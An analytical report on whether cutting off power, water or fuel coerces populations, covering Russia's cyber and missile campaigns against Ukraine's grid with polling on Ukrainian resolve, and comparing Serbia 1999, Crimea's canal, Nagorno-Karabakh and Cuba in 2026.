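Unlike Iran's government, which cut off cities that its own police controlled, Russia has had to attack Ukraine's power system from outside. It had no police in Kyiv and did not run the grid, so all it could offer was to stop attacking. Russian hackers first blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015, and since October 2022 Russian forces have bombed power stations and substations through five successive autumns. Pollsters have asked Ukrainians throughout whether they want to give in, so this case provides better evidence than most of how a long series of blackouts affects a population's resolve.

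### The cyberattacks

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies within half an hour of one another. They used the companies' own remote-control tools from outside to open breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The first figure, 80,000, came from one company alone, according to a joint analysis by E-ISAC, an American grid-security centre, and SANS, a training company. The attackers also flooded call centres with fake calls and wiped computers to slow the recovery.

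CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American government programme on industrial security, traces the attackers' preparations to deceptive emails sent in May 2014, about 19 months before the attack. Yet the power was back within one to six hours. According to OT Security Notes' *Ukraine power grid* (2026), crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, but the companies needed months to rebuild their computer systems.

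The attack of 17 December 2016 hit one high-voltage substation north of Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's supply for just over an hour. This time malware, called Industroyer, sent the switching commands itself, which could in principle let a small team attack many sites at once. Staff again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik, a security researcher, later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that crews would damage the grid as they reconnected it. If he is right, the attackers had learned from 2015 that the main obstacle was the crews' ability to restore power by hand, but they failed to overcome it.

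Six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency response team stopped an attack that used a new version of the Industroyer malware, which the hackers had set to run on the evening of 8 April 2022. A deputy energy minister said the attack would have left about two million people without electricity. This estimate is weaker evidence than the figures for 2015, because it comes from the defending side and describes an outage that didn't happen.

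The next attack did cause an outage. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Russian military hacking group, which had broken into a utility by June, used the utility's own control software to open substation breakers on 10 October 2022. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* (2023), which also reports an analyst's view that the attack's purpose was psychological. That is hard to judge because 20 Ukrainian cities were under attack at the time, with 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones, according to ZeroSecurity's *Latest Ukrainian power outage linked to Sandworm cyber group* (2023), so few residents would have noticed that hackers had caused one of the outages.

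| Attack | Known preparation | Who lost power | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 19 months | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | Months | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply | A little over an hour |
| April 2022 | More than a month | Nobody, according to officials | – |
| October 2022 | More than three months | No public figure | Less than a day |

None of these attacks came with a public demand. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, suggests that the first was most likely a test. A test can still frighten people, but residents had no reason to bargain for power because they got it back the same evening.

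### Missiles and drones

Russia's bombing of the grid came with demands. The bombing began in earnest on 10 October 2022, and Vladimir Putin presented it as retaliation for an explosion on the bridge to Crimea. That November his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. Russia had just declared four more Ukrainian regions its own, so meeting its demands would have meant giving up a large part of the country.

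Damage to Ukraine's power grid built up over several years. On 23 November 2022 a single wave of missiles blacked out most of the country and disconnected its nuclear power stations. The International Energy Agency estimated that during 2022 and 2023 Russia occupied, damaged or destroyed about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and damaged about half of its large substations. More strikes in the spring of 2024 knocked out roughly 9 gigawatts of generation. In September 2024 the agency warned that winter supply could fall 6 gigawatts, or about a third, short of peak demand, and United Nations human rights monitors reported forecasts of cuts lasting 4 to 18 hours a day. The winter was mild, and the cuts were mostly shorter than forecast.

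The following winter was much worse. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine could generate 11 of the 18 gigawatts it needed. Thousands of apartment blocks in Kyiv lost their heating in hard frost, and Mayor Vitali Klitschko said that about 600,000 people left the city that month. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) calls it the hardest winter of the war.

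The latest campaign began at the end of summer 2026. On the night of 13 October, strikes badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power (Global Rift, *The War on the Grid*, 2026). Zelensky said Russia launched 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles on 3 November, most of them at the energy system (Fakti.bg, *Russia launches massive strikes on energy facilities in Ukraine*). DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, had to stop generating at three thermal power plants. On 8 November an attack cut off power to 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone (RFE/RL, *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*). In early December drones struck a power plant near Kharkiv, and Russia also hit high-voltage substations in the Kyiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions (Interfax-Ukraine, *Koretsky*).

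An online survey of 1,200 people in late October gives a rough idea of how the power cuts affected daily life (Слово и дело, *Три четверти киевлян сидят без света более 4 часов в сутки*, 2026). In the previous two weeks, 27 per cent of respondents had typically lost power for four to eight hours a day, and 15 per cent for longer. In Kyiv, the shares were 45 and 30 per cent. Only 1 per cent of respondents in the capital had no cuts, compared with 32 per cent in the south.

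If we take the middle of each range, and ten hours for the longest, the average person lost just under four hours of power a day. That is some 115 million person-hours a day, assuming about 30 million people live in government-controlled Ukraine. In the 2015 cyberattack, people lost at most about 3.4 million person-hours, assuming two or three people per customer and the full six hours for everyone. So people lost roughly thirty times as many hours of power on an ordinary day in October 2026, before the heaviest attacks of the season, as in the largest successful cyberattack. The comparison probably understates the gap, because people with no electricity are less likely to fill in an online survey.

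#### Heat, water and phones

Power cuts in Ukrainian cities quickly disrupt other services. *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine’s energy system* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the attack of 3 November cut off water in Kyiv. District heating, which sends hot water from central plants to whole neighbourhoods, needs electricity for its pumps, and some of the plants that supply it also generate power. By mid-November three such plants in Kyiv had stopped generating electricity, a loss of about 1.3 gigawatts, according to the Ukrainian news site Telegraf. The prime minister said that 87 per cent of the country's heating companies had started the heating season, while some had left the heat off to protect their equipment from attack.

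Phone networks also fail during power cuts, and a household with a battery for its lamps still can't keep the nearest phone mast running. In surveys by the research company Active Group, 37 per cent of respondents said losing mobile and internet service was harder to bear than losing electricity, Interfax-Ukraine reported in November.

The death toll is much harder to establish. UN monitors counted more than 100 civilians killed in strikes on energy and other essential infrastructure during the first winter. The count excludes people who later died from cold, a failed medical device or a fall on a dark staircase, because nobody can reliably separate these deaths from those that would have happened anyway.

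Russia says its targets serve the Ukrainian army. Its defence ministry said the sites it struck on 3 November supplied arms factories and troops, and some probably did, since factories and homes share a grid. In 2024 the International Criminal Court found reasonable grounds to believe, the standard for an arrest warrant, that the first winter's strikes targeted civilian objects, and that where a site had military value, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. It issued warrants for the commanders of Russia's long-range bombers and Black Sea Fleet, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, and later for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Russia does not recognise the court, and the strikes have continued.

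### Did Ukrainians become readier to give in?

In phone surveys of about 1,000 people each, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked whether respondents would accept territorial losses to end the war quickly. Until May 2023 only 8 to 10 per cent said yes, according to Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions* (2024), so the first winter of blackouts had no visible effect on their answers.

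Support for concessions then rose to 19 per cent by the end of 2023, 26 per cent in February 2024 and 32 per cent that May (Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians against territorial concessions* (2024)). Most of that rise came before the big strikes on power stations in spring 2024, during a winter with few long outages. Ukraine's counteroffensive had failed in the summer of 2023, and the US Congress had held up military aid for months. Both made victory look less likely, which explains the change better than power cuts most people were not experiencing.

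The share of Ukrainians willing to accept territorial concessions reached 38 per cent in October 2025, then fell to 33 per cent by December, after two months of heavy strikes, according to Censor.NET's *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*. Opposition barely changed, and most of the fall was offset by a rise in the share who didn't know.

KIIS also asks how long people would endure the war and whether they would give up the rest of Donbas, the eastern area that Russia most wants, in exchange for security guarantees.

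| Survey, 2026 | Would endure as long as necessary | Reject ceding Donbas | Open to ceding Donbas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 January | 65% | 52% | 40% |
| Mid-February | 52% | – | – |
| Early March | 54% | 62% | 33% |
| Later in spring | 48% | 57% | 36% |
| 20 July–3 August | 61% | – | – |
| 12–21 September | 62% | – | – |
| 8–16 October | 62% | 61% | 35% |

The fall in Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war after January is the best evidence that blackouts wear people down. *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (UNN, 2026) reports a 13-point drop in about three weeks at the end of a terrible winter. That drop is too large to be sampling error. *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* (Aris, 2026) puts the low point in April. The figure recovered over the summer, when people need less electricity and no heating.

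But over the same weeks people became less willing to give up Donbas. The share rejecting the idea rose from 52 per cent in late January, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026), to 62 per cent in early March. If cold and darkness had been pushing people towards Russia's terms, rejection should have fallen along with endurance. UNN adds that the people whose endurance fell were mainly those already inclined to accept a difficult exchange over the Donetsk region. They may have been tired of waiting for a deal they already favoured.

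In late August and early September, KIIS asked what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heat and sewage that winter. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*, reports that 77 per cent wanted to keep fighting, while 12 per cent would accept any Russian demand. When KIIS asked again in October, the shares were 76 and 15 per cent, according to Radio Svoboda, changes small enough to be due to chance. In October 2022, 86 per cent wanted to continue the armed struggle despite the bombardment, but that question offered a different alternative, negotiations with concessions.

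The 77 per cent figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the only alternative was to accept any demand, even one that looked like defeat. Someone willing to give up one district for a winter without attacks had no answer to choose. Other wordings produce very different majorities. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026) describes a KIIS question in which 61 per cent backed territorial concessions that came with EU membership, security guarantees and reconstruction. In a survey by another organisation, reported in October by ForUA, about 52 per cent accepted, or leaned towards accepting, territorial compromise to end the war. Many Ukrainians will evidently consider a painful deal, but most won't accept one that leaves Russia free to attack again.

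#### Why the blackouts can't take the credit

Too much else was happening at once to isolate the effect of the attacks on the power grid. *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Washington eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities. KIIS was already conducting a survey when the American pressure began. *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents rejected the loss of Donbas in the first two days, compared with 61 per cent over the whole survey. The difference is too small to prove that the pressure backfired, but there is no sign that the pressure worked.

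Comparing regions is more informative, because power cuts vary by region while the front line, the president and the allies are the same for everyone. The places with the worst blackouts were not the most willing to concede. Kyiv had much longer outages than the east of the country in late October, yet 66 per cent of people in Kyiv rejected ceding Donbas that month, against 51 per cent in the east, where the front is close. Kyiv also had the highest share in favour of resistance, 83 per cent, in the hypothetical question about a winter without services.

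This comparison has its own problems. Kyiv was more hostile to Russia than the east was before the attacks began. A national sample of 1,000 includes perhaps 100 people from the capital, so small differences are unreliable. The surveys also leave out Ukrainians who went abroad after the invasion, and people who moved from Kyiv to western Ukraine no longer count as Kyiv respondents. If the people who found the blackouts hardest left first, those who remained would look more resolute even if nobody had changed their mind.

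Not everyone who wants to leave can. In the Слово и дело survey, 23 per cent of respondents wanted to spend the winter somewhere with better power and heating but lacked the money or a place to stay (*23% украинцев хотели бы перезимовать там, где есть свет*, 2026). Only 3.5 per cent already had a plan to leave. In Kyiv, a third of respondents wanted to leave but couldn't.

The blackouts may have damaged the government in other ways. According to Слово и дело, 65 per cent of respondents blamed Russia for the return of power cuts, but 33 per cent (39 per cent in Kyiv) also blamed the government and the energy ministry for preparing badly. Schelling thought gradual pressure could make the damage look like the victim's own fault, and here it partly did. But these respondents were angry that their government had failed to protect the power stations. That is a reason to demand more concrete shielding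 and air defence, and it doesn't show that they wanted to surrender.

Fear of what would follow surrender seems to explain much of this. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, attributes Ukrainians' endurance to their view of the war as a fight for existence and their dread of occupation. By Pape's formula, a Ukrainian who expects worse harm under Russian rule than in an unheated flat gains nothing by conceding. The same commentary reports that 77 per cent thought Ukraine could go on defending itself effectively, so most also saw a point in holding out.

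### What Ukraine's government conceded

Ukraine has shifted its position considerably since 2022, when it aimed to recover all its territory by force. In March 2025 its negotiators agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Russian state agency TASS, they also accepted for the first time at those talks that a peace might leave about 20 per cent of the country outside Kyiv's control. Russia already occupied nearly all of that land. In December 2025 Zelensky offered to drop Ukraine's bid to join NATO in exchange for binding security guarantees from the United States and Europe.

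American pressure explains the timing of these moves better than Russian missiles do. A week before the March talks, Washington suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, and it restored them once Ukraine accepted the ceasefire. Much like Truman's treatment of the French army, this cut-off came with a clear demand and a quick reward. The NATO offer came during a period of heavy strikes, but also a few weeks after the United States presented a peace plan that leaned towards Russia's demands. The blackouts may have made ministers more eager for a deal, but nobody has produced evidence that they were decisive.

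Ukraine has not conceded Russia's main demand. On 30 January 2026, in the coldest part of the hardest winter, Zelensky refused to compromise on Donbas or the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant (Vedomosti's *Число готовых к территориальным уступкам украинцев выросло до 40%* (2026)). At the start of December 2026 he proposed a ceasefire along the existing front line, which would let Russia keep the territory it had taken but give it no more. By Pape's standard the campaign has so far failed, since more than four years of pressure have not produced the concession Russia wanted. A later settlement could still include that concession, but it would then be very hard to tell how much the blackouts had contributed.

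### The truces on energy targets

Truces on energy targets gave Russia a chance to show Ukrainians that it would keep a promise to stop attacks if they complied with its demands. On 18 March 2025, after a call with Donald Trump, Putin agreed to stop attacking energy sites for 30 days. Ukraine had wanted a general ceasefire but accepted the narrower truce. Each government soon accused the other of violations, and the truce lapsed in April. In late January 2026, during a spell of extreme cold, Putin agreed to another pause at Trump's request. Russia resumed large strikes within days.

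By the autumn of 2026 Ukraine had leverage of its own. Its drones had been hitting Russian oil refineries, and Russia was short of fuel. On 13 September Trump urged Zelensky to stop attacking Russian diesel facilities, and two days later the Kremlin conditionally welcomed his idea of a mutual moratorium, according to The News International's *Russia-Ukraine energy truce?* (2026). Radio Svoboda reported that Kyiv wanted guarantees before it gave up the refinery strikes. A damaged refinery takes months to repair, but drones can attack it again, so under a moratorium each side would have to trust the other not to resume attacks at very short notice.

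Around 12 October Trump declared an energy ceasefire in force and said both sides had agreed. Zelensky supported it but was still waiting for details (Open Magazine's *Ukraine Backs Trump’s Energy Ceasefire Proposal*). Russia attacked 26 energy sites on the night of the 13th. A month later Zelensky said Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had given no firm answer on a mutual halt, saying that only Putin could decide, and he described the proposal as rejected (Report's *Zelenskyy* (2026)). On 19 November Ukraine's European allies called for a truce for the whole winter, but Moscow had not agreed, according to UNN's *Russia was offered an energy truce for the entire winter* (2026).

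*Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Atalan, 2026) argues that a truce would need a short list of protected sites, independent satellite monitoring and penalties that grow with each violation. Those measures would help settle disputes over who fired first, but they would do less to stop a leader who decides that bombing is more useful than the truce.

Very small truces have worked better. The International Atomic Energy Agency has several times arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair power lines to the Zaporizhzhia plant, whose reactors need electricity for cooling even when shut down. The plant lost all outside power on 25 November 2026 for the 28th time in the war, and Russia proposed another pause for repairs from 5 December, according to Infokava's *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). Both sides would suffer from a nuclear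 accident there, and the repairs take only days, but shelling keeps breaking the repaired lines.

### How Ukraine kept the system running

Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, spreads shortages through rolling blackouts. Most people lose power for part of the day and often know the hours in advance, so they can plan when to charge batteries, cook and use lifts. This considerably weakens the coercive pressure, because scheduled outages are miserable but less frightening than a sudden collapse. After the largest attacks, however, Ukrenergo has to make emergency cuts without warning.

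Repair crews do the most important work, patching damaged substations with whatever equipment will fit, some of it from closed plants elsewhere in Europe. They often return to the same site a few weeks later. One DTEK installation in the Odesa region had come under fire repeatedly in the two months before the attack of 3 November. Large transformers are the main difficulty. They can weigh several hundred tonnes and take a year or more to build, and Ukraine can't keep a spare for every site. Crews also work under threat of a second strike, and Russian attacks have killed many energy workers.

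Ukraine has built concrete shelters and cages of stone around transformers. These stop fragments and some drones, but a direct hit from a heavy missile can still destroy the equipment. At a November discussion reported by Interfax-Ukraine, energy specialists called for tighter checks on officials' spending on the shelters, a reserve of equipment and more small power stations. In surveys presented there, about 80 per cent of people thought the government had prepared inadequately for winter.

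Imports help a little. In March 2022 Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's, and by the end of 2024 it could import about 2 gigawatts, a little over a tenth of its peak winter demand. But the electricity arrives in the west, so it still needs working substations to reach Kyiv and Kharkiv. Small gas turbines, solar panels, batteries and diesel generators depend less on substations because they sit beside the hospital or pumping station that uses them. They are also harder to target, since an attacker has to find and hit hundreds of them to do the damage that one missile could do at a large plant. Two days after the October attack, Ukrenergo's chief executive advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power.

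How much Ukraine has to repair depends on its air defence. Ukrainian guns, fighter aircraft and cheap interceptor drones can bring down many of the slower drones, but stopping a ballistic missile usually takes a Patriot interceptor, which is American-made and scarce. A Patriot battery protecting a power station is unavailable to protect troops or factories, so the campaign has some value to Russia as military denial even if it changes no civilian's mind. The campaign also gives Washington more influence over Ukraine, which depends on the United States for the interceptors.

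### What the campaign took from Russia

Very few Russians had to be near the people whose power they were cutting off. Launching the attack of 3 November would have taken about 230 people, assuming a bomber crew of seven for every eight cruise missiles, a vehicle crew of three for every two ballistic missiles, and a team of five for every ten drones. Mechanics, planners, guards and intelligence staff would bring the total into the thousands, nearly all of them far behind the front.

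Making the weapons took many more people. If each drone cost $50,000 and each missile $2 million, that one attack used up about $165 million of weapons, and Russia has repeated such attacks for years. It has built a large drone industry, including a factory complex in Tatarstan with thousands of workers, and expanded missile production. Ukrainian operators, unlike the utilities in Texas, would not obey an order to cut the power, so Russia had to keep destroying equipment as they repaired it.

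The cyberattacks cost much less than the missile strikes. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations that included the 2015 and 2016 attacks on the grid. Others were certainly involved, but even a few dozen people would be a tiny force compared with a missile industry. Each attack also cut power for only a few hours.

Russia also had an army on the ground. In 2025 Putin said it had more than 700,000 troops in the war zone. They hold the territory that Russia wants recognised as its own and threaten to take more, so any Ukrainian official considering a concession has to weigh the risk of further offensives as well as further blackouts.

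## Has cutting off power, water or supplies worked elsewhere without an invasion?

Russia bombed Ukraine's grid while its army was invading, so that campaign can't show what a cut-off achieves by itself. Serbia in 1999, Crimea from 2014, Nagorno-Karabakh in 2022 and 2023, and Cuba in 2026 are better examples, because in each a government kept up the pressure for weeks, months or years without sending in troops to take what it wanted. Troops were usually nearby, though, and in two of the four cases an army eventually decided the outcome.

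### Serbia, 1999

In early 1999 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement, which would have sharply limited his troops and police in Kosovo and brought in a NATO-led force. NATO began bombing on 24 March and continued for 78 days.

NATO first hit the electricity system in early May with bombs that scattered conductive fibres to short-circuit equipment, and later used explosives. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a study for the US Air Force, reports that the attacks of 22 May alone cut about 70 per cent of Serbia's power. Many towns also lost running water. By June NATO had also destroyed or damaged 50 bridges, both of the country's oil refineries and 14 factories. On 3 June Milosevic accepted terms that required all his forces to leave Kosovo.

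Hosmer concludes that Milosevic yielded mainly because he feared the bombing that would follow a refusal. Milosevic and his colleagues thought NATO was ready to destroy everything still standing, including the power stations and telephone system. Losing electricity probably worried them most. A long outage would have shut down water and sewage services and, once winter came, threatened the heating in 75 per cent of Serbian homes.

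Damage to the Yugoslav army seems to have mattered much less, since most of its tanks and guns in Kosovo survived. Fewer than 15 per cent of the nearly 10,000 points that NATO hit were power and fuel sites, bridges, factories, communications sites or government buildings, yet Hosmer thinks the attacks on them produced most of the pressure to settle. Milosevic's associates owned some of those factories, and their families also lived through the blackouts in Belgrade.

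The effect of the power cuts in particular is harder to show. Vuk Draskovic, a deputy prime minister, publicly called for a compromise on 25 April, about a week before the first strikes on the grid. Families afraid for reservists serving in Kosovo started the antiwar protests in south-central Serbia in May. The bombing also killed around 500 civilians, and nobody can separate the effect of people's fear of more bombing from the effect of losing power.

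Milosevic also lost his main source of hope. He had expected Russia to press NATO to stop, but President Boris Yeltsin agreed to back NATO's central demands, and a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped deliver them on 2 June. In Pape's formula, losing Russia's support lowered p(B), the chance that resistance would succeed, whereas the blackouts increased the harm from resisting.

How much the threat of invasion mattered is the most disputed question. Hosmer ranks it as a lesser factor, because NATO had not agreed to invade and would have needed two to three months to assemble the troops. But he also reports that Moscow apparently believed an invasion was coming, and that this helped persuade Yeltsin to abandon Belgrade. If so, much of the threat's effect came through Russia, and we would underrate it by considering only what Milosevic himself feared.

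NATO had also made it slightly easier for Milosevic to concede. The Rambouillet terms would have let its troops move throughout Yugoslavia, and a referendum might have decided Kosovo's future. The June settlement allowed the troops only into Kosovo and left out the referendum, so Milosevic could claim a partial victory.

The evidence on why Milosevic, a secretive man, gave in is thin. Hosmer had no internal Yugoslav records and relied heavily on statements by Milosevic and his associates, who had a reason to blame overwhelming force for a humiliating retreat. Still, Milosevic gave up control of Kosovo before NATO had an invasion force in place. The alliance then needed tens of thousands of NATO-led troops, who moved in under the agreement, to secure the territory.

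Hosmer doubts that heavier bombing of Belgrade at the start would have ended the war much sooner, because it might have left Serbia's leaders with little more to lose by holding out.

### Crimea's canal, 2014–2022

In April 2014, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine almost completely closed the North Crimean Canal. The 400-kilometre Soviet waterway carried water from the Dnipro river and met up to 85 per cent of the peninsula's fresh water needs. Closing it took very few people because the canal begins on the mainland, where work crews could dam it without encountering Russian soldiers.

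Ukrainian officials said Crimea had not paid its water bills. Russia's agriculture minister, Nikolai Fyodorov, offered to pay them, but AgriBusiness Global's *Crimean Agriculture Uncertain Amid Service Disruptions* reported that hardly any water came. It seems only the return of Crimea would have satisfied Kyiv. In early 2020 a leading member of Zelensky's party suggested trading water for Russian compromises over Donbas, but quickly dropped the idea. So for most of eight years Russia had no smaller concession it could make to get the water back.

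Farmers suffered first, since agriculture had used between two thirds and four fifths of the canal's water. Rice and fish ponds took 60 per cent of that share, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *A well that runs dry* (2023). The Moscow Times' *Water War With Ukraine to Devastate Crimean Harvest* reported that Fyodorov expected farmers to lose all or part of the harvest on 120,000 hectares. According to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, irrigated land shrank from about 140,000 hectares in 2013 to 10,000 in 2015 and had recovered only to 17,000 by 2018. The newspaper also reported that Crimea's agriculture ministry put the losses at 14 billion roubles ($210 million) a year.

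Households were easier to supply from local reservoirs and wells because they used only about 103 million cubic metres a year, compared with 950 million for farming, according to Kyiv Post's *What’s up with the Crimea water crisis?*. The cut did not reach most people's taps until the drought of 2020, six years later. Szeligowski's *Water Shortages in Occupied Crimea* reports that officials in Simferopol, a city of more than 300,000 people, rationed piped water to six hours a day. Officials in Sevastopol warned that their city might run out by the end of the year.

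Russia could afford to wait out the water cut. It allocated more than $686 million to the water problem, less than a fifth of what it spent on the road and rail bridge to Crimea, and promised to compensate farmers for part of their losses. The yearly loss to farming was about 0.01% of Russia's national income. Moscow valued Crimea far more than that, so the cut was never likely to change its mind.

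The water shortage was also awkward for Ukraine, because it regarded the people without tap water as its own citizens. *Pray For Rain* (Wesolowsky, 2020) called the shortage a headache for Moscow and a dilemma for Kyiv.

Russia eventually took the water by force. Russia said on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, that it had captured the canal, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Captured Key Water Supply Route to Crimea* (2022). An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022) says that Russian forces blew up Ukraine's dam two days into the invasion and that the water was flowing again by June. Russia was also marching on Kyiv, so the canal can hardly have been its main reason for invading. But a stronger enemy can seize a dam whose location it knows, and Ukraine could not hold this one.

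Russia kept the water only until June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam, which was under Russian occupation, emptied the reservoir that feeds the canal.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–2023

Nagorno-Karabakh, an ethnic Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, had governed itself since the 1990s. After Azerbaijan won a war over the region in 2020, only one road, the Lachin Corridor, connected the enclave to Armenia. About 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were there partly to guard the road.

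On 12 December 2022, Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental activists blocked the Lachin Corridor. They demanded an end to gold and copper mining in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan's government denied any involvement, according to Global Voices' *Lachin Corridor standoff between Azerbaijan and Armenia enters third month* (2023). The government instead justified the restrictions on the road by saying that Armenia used it to smuggle weapons.

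The enclave's gas came through a pipe that crossed land under Azerbaijani control, according to OC Media's *Nagorno-Karabakh reports gas cut for second time since start of blockade*. By the end of March 2023 Azerbaijan had interrupted the supply more than ten times, according to UIC (2023), an Armenian non-profit. The only high-voltage line from Armenia had been out of action since 9 January. During an earlier gas failure, the Armenian magazine EVN Report says, Azerbaijan refused to let repair crews in and mended the pipe itself about three weeks later. The gas stopped again within days, and Armenia accused Azerbaijan of fitting a valve during the repair.

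When the gas failed, people turned to electric heaters, which put more strain on a grid already short of power. Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed a mother who had stood for two hours in freezing weather to buy eggs and did all her cooking and housework in the few hours she had electricity. The International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to reopen the road that February, but Yapparova (2023), in *Living in limbo*, found that the ruling made no practical difference. From mid-June Azerbaijan stopped nearly all deliveries, including the Red Cross's, and by August people were queuing overnight for bread.

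Over these months it became clear that Azerbaijan's main demand was for the enclave's government to dissolve itself and the residents to accept Azerbaijani rule. In May President Ilham Aliyev told the enclave's leaders to disband their parliament, offered to consider an amnesty and reminded them that his army could act whenever it chose. Firstpost's *Blackouts to food shortage* (2023) reports that Armenia and many Karabakh Armenians believed his real aim was to drive the population out, which Azerbaijan denied.

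The blockade may have won some lesser concessions. Ruben Vardanyan, who headed the enclave's government, lost his post in February after Aliyev had refused to deal with him, and talks followed within days. In May Armenia's prime minister said his country was willing to recognise Azerbaijan's borders as including Karabakh. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the two sides agreed on 9 September to reopen both the Lachin road and a road from Azerbaijan that the enclave's leaders had long refused to use. Aid arrived by the Azerbaijani road three days later. The blockade wasn't the only pressure for these concessions, since Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 and Russia's preoccupation with Ukraine also made them more likely.

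None of these steps brought the enclave relief, and a target has little reason to comply unless it expects relief. The road stayed closed after Vardanyan left office. Ten days after the agreement on the roads, Azerbaijan attacked, saying it was responding to deaths from landmines. About 24 hours later, the enclave's forces agreed to disarm. Azerbaijan then let people leave through the corridor, and more than 100,000, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia in little over a week. An explosion at a fuel depot killed around 200 people, many of whom had been queuing for petrol to leave.

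By Pape's standard, the blockade failed as coercion, because the target kept its institutions and army until it lost a battle. But the blockade probably helped prepare the attack, since the defenders were short of fuel and their families were hungry. If Azerbaijan wanted people to leave, the blockade was poorly suited to coercing them, because for most of its duration it also made leaving difficult.

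### Cuba, 2026

Until January 2026, Cuba got most of its imported oil from Venezuela. On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump was then able to make Venezuela stop the shipments, according to Hindustan Times' *Entrepreneurs in Cuba are snapping up American fuels*. On 29 January, Trump signed an order against Cuba's other oil suppliers, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (2026). The commerce secretary identifies any country that directly or indirectly provides Cuba with oil. The secretary of state then recommends a tariff on that country's goods, and the president makes the final decision.

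The threat of tariffs on Cuba's oil suppliers seems to have been enough. Mexico stopped selling, and *Supreme Court Decision Deals a Blow to Trump's Use of Tariffs*, by CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of the policy, reported that oil shipments fell to zero. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the law Trump had relied on does not authorise tariffs. He withdrew the tariffs but kept the national emergency in force, according to Leadership Now Project's *Cuba Oil Supplier Tariffs (IEEPA)*.

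Cuba's oil supply still didn't recover, and The Wall Street Journal's *The US cut Cuba off from the world’s oil* found that only one tanker, from Russia, had docked since the blockade began. Cuba's government accuses Washington of threatening tanker owners with sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Cuba denounces U.S. fuel blockade on power generation* (2026). The United States had also intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel bound for the island by October, according to CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026).

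#### The grid and private fuel

Cuba generates more than 80 per cent of its electricity from oil. In May the government said it had run out of diesel and fuel oil, and crowds protested in Havana (Green (2026), in *US presidency*). Counts of nationwide blackouts differ, perhaps because some include partial collapses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Maximum Pressure Campaign on Cuba, Explained* (2026) lists three in March alone, but an AFP report in South China Morning Post, *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026), counted only three by early July. The third left 9.6 million people without power. *Díaz-Canel promete empleo y “justicia social” con la transición energética* (2026), from the Miami broadcaster América TeVé, put the total at nine by 2 December.

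The ordinary daily cuts are now nearly as bad. The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) reports that the state utility was short of power for all 24 hours of 30 November. It expected to have 1,058 megawatts for the next evening's peak, about 38 per cent of the 2,780 megawatts demanded. The blockade made a failing system much worse, but nobody has measured by how much. Seven generating units were out of action because of breakdowns or maintenance, some of Cuba's plants are more than 40 years old, and the whole grid had already collapsed several times before 2026.

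*Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* (Peralta, 2026) reports that 19 of 26 dialysis machines still work at Havana's Institute of Nephrology, and that surgeons there have not transplanted any kidneys this year because they lack medicine and supplies. A doctor at the institute asked how any of this was her patients' fault.

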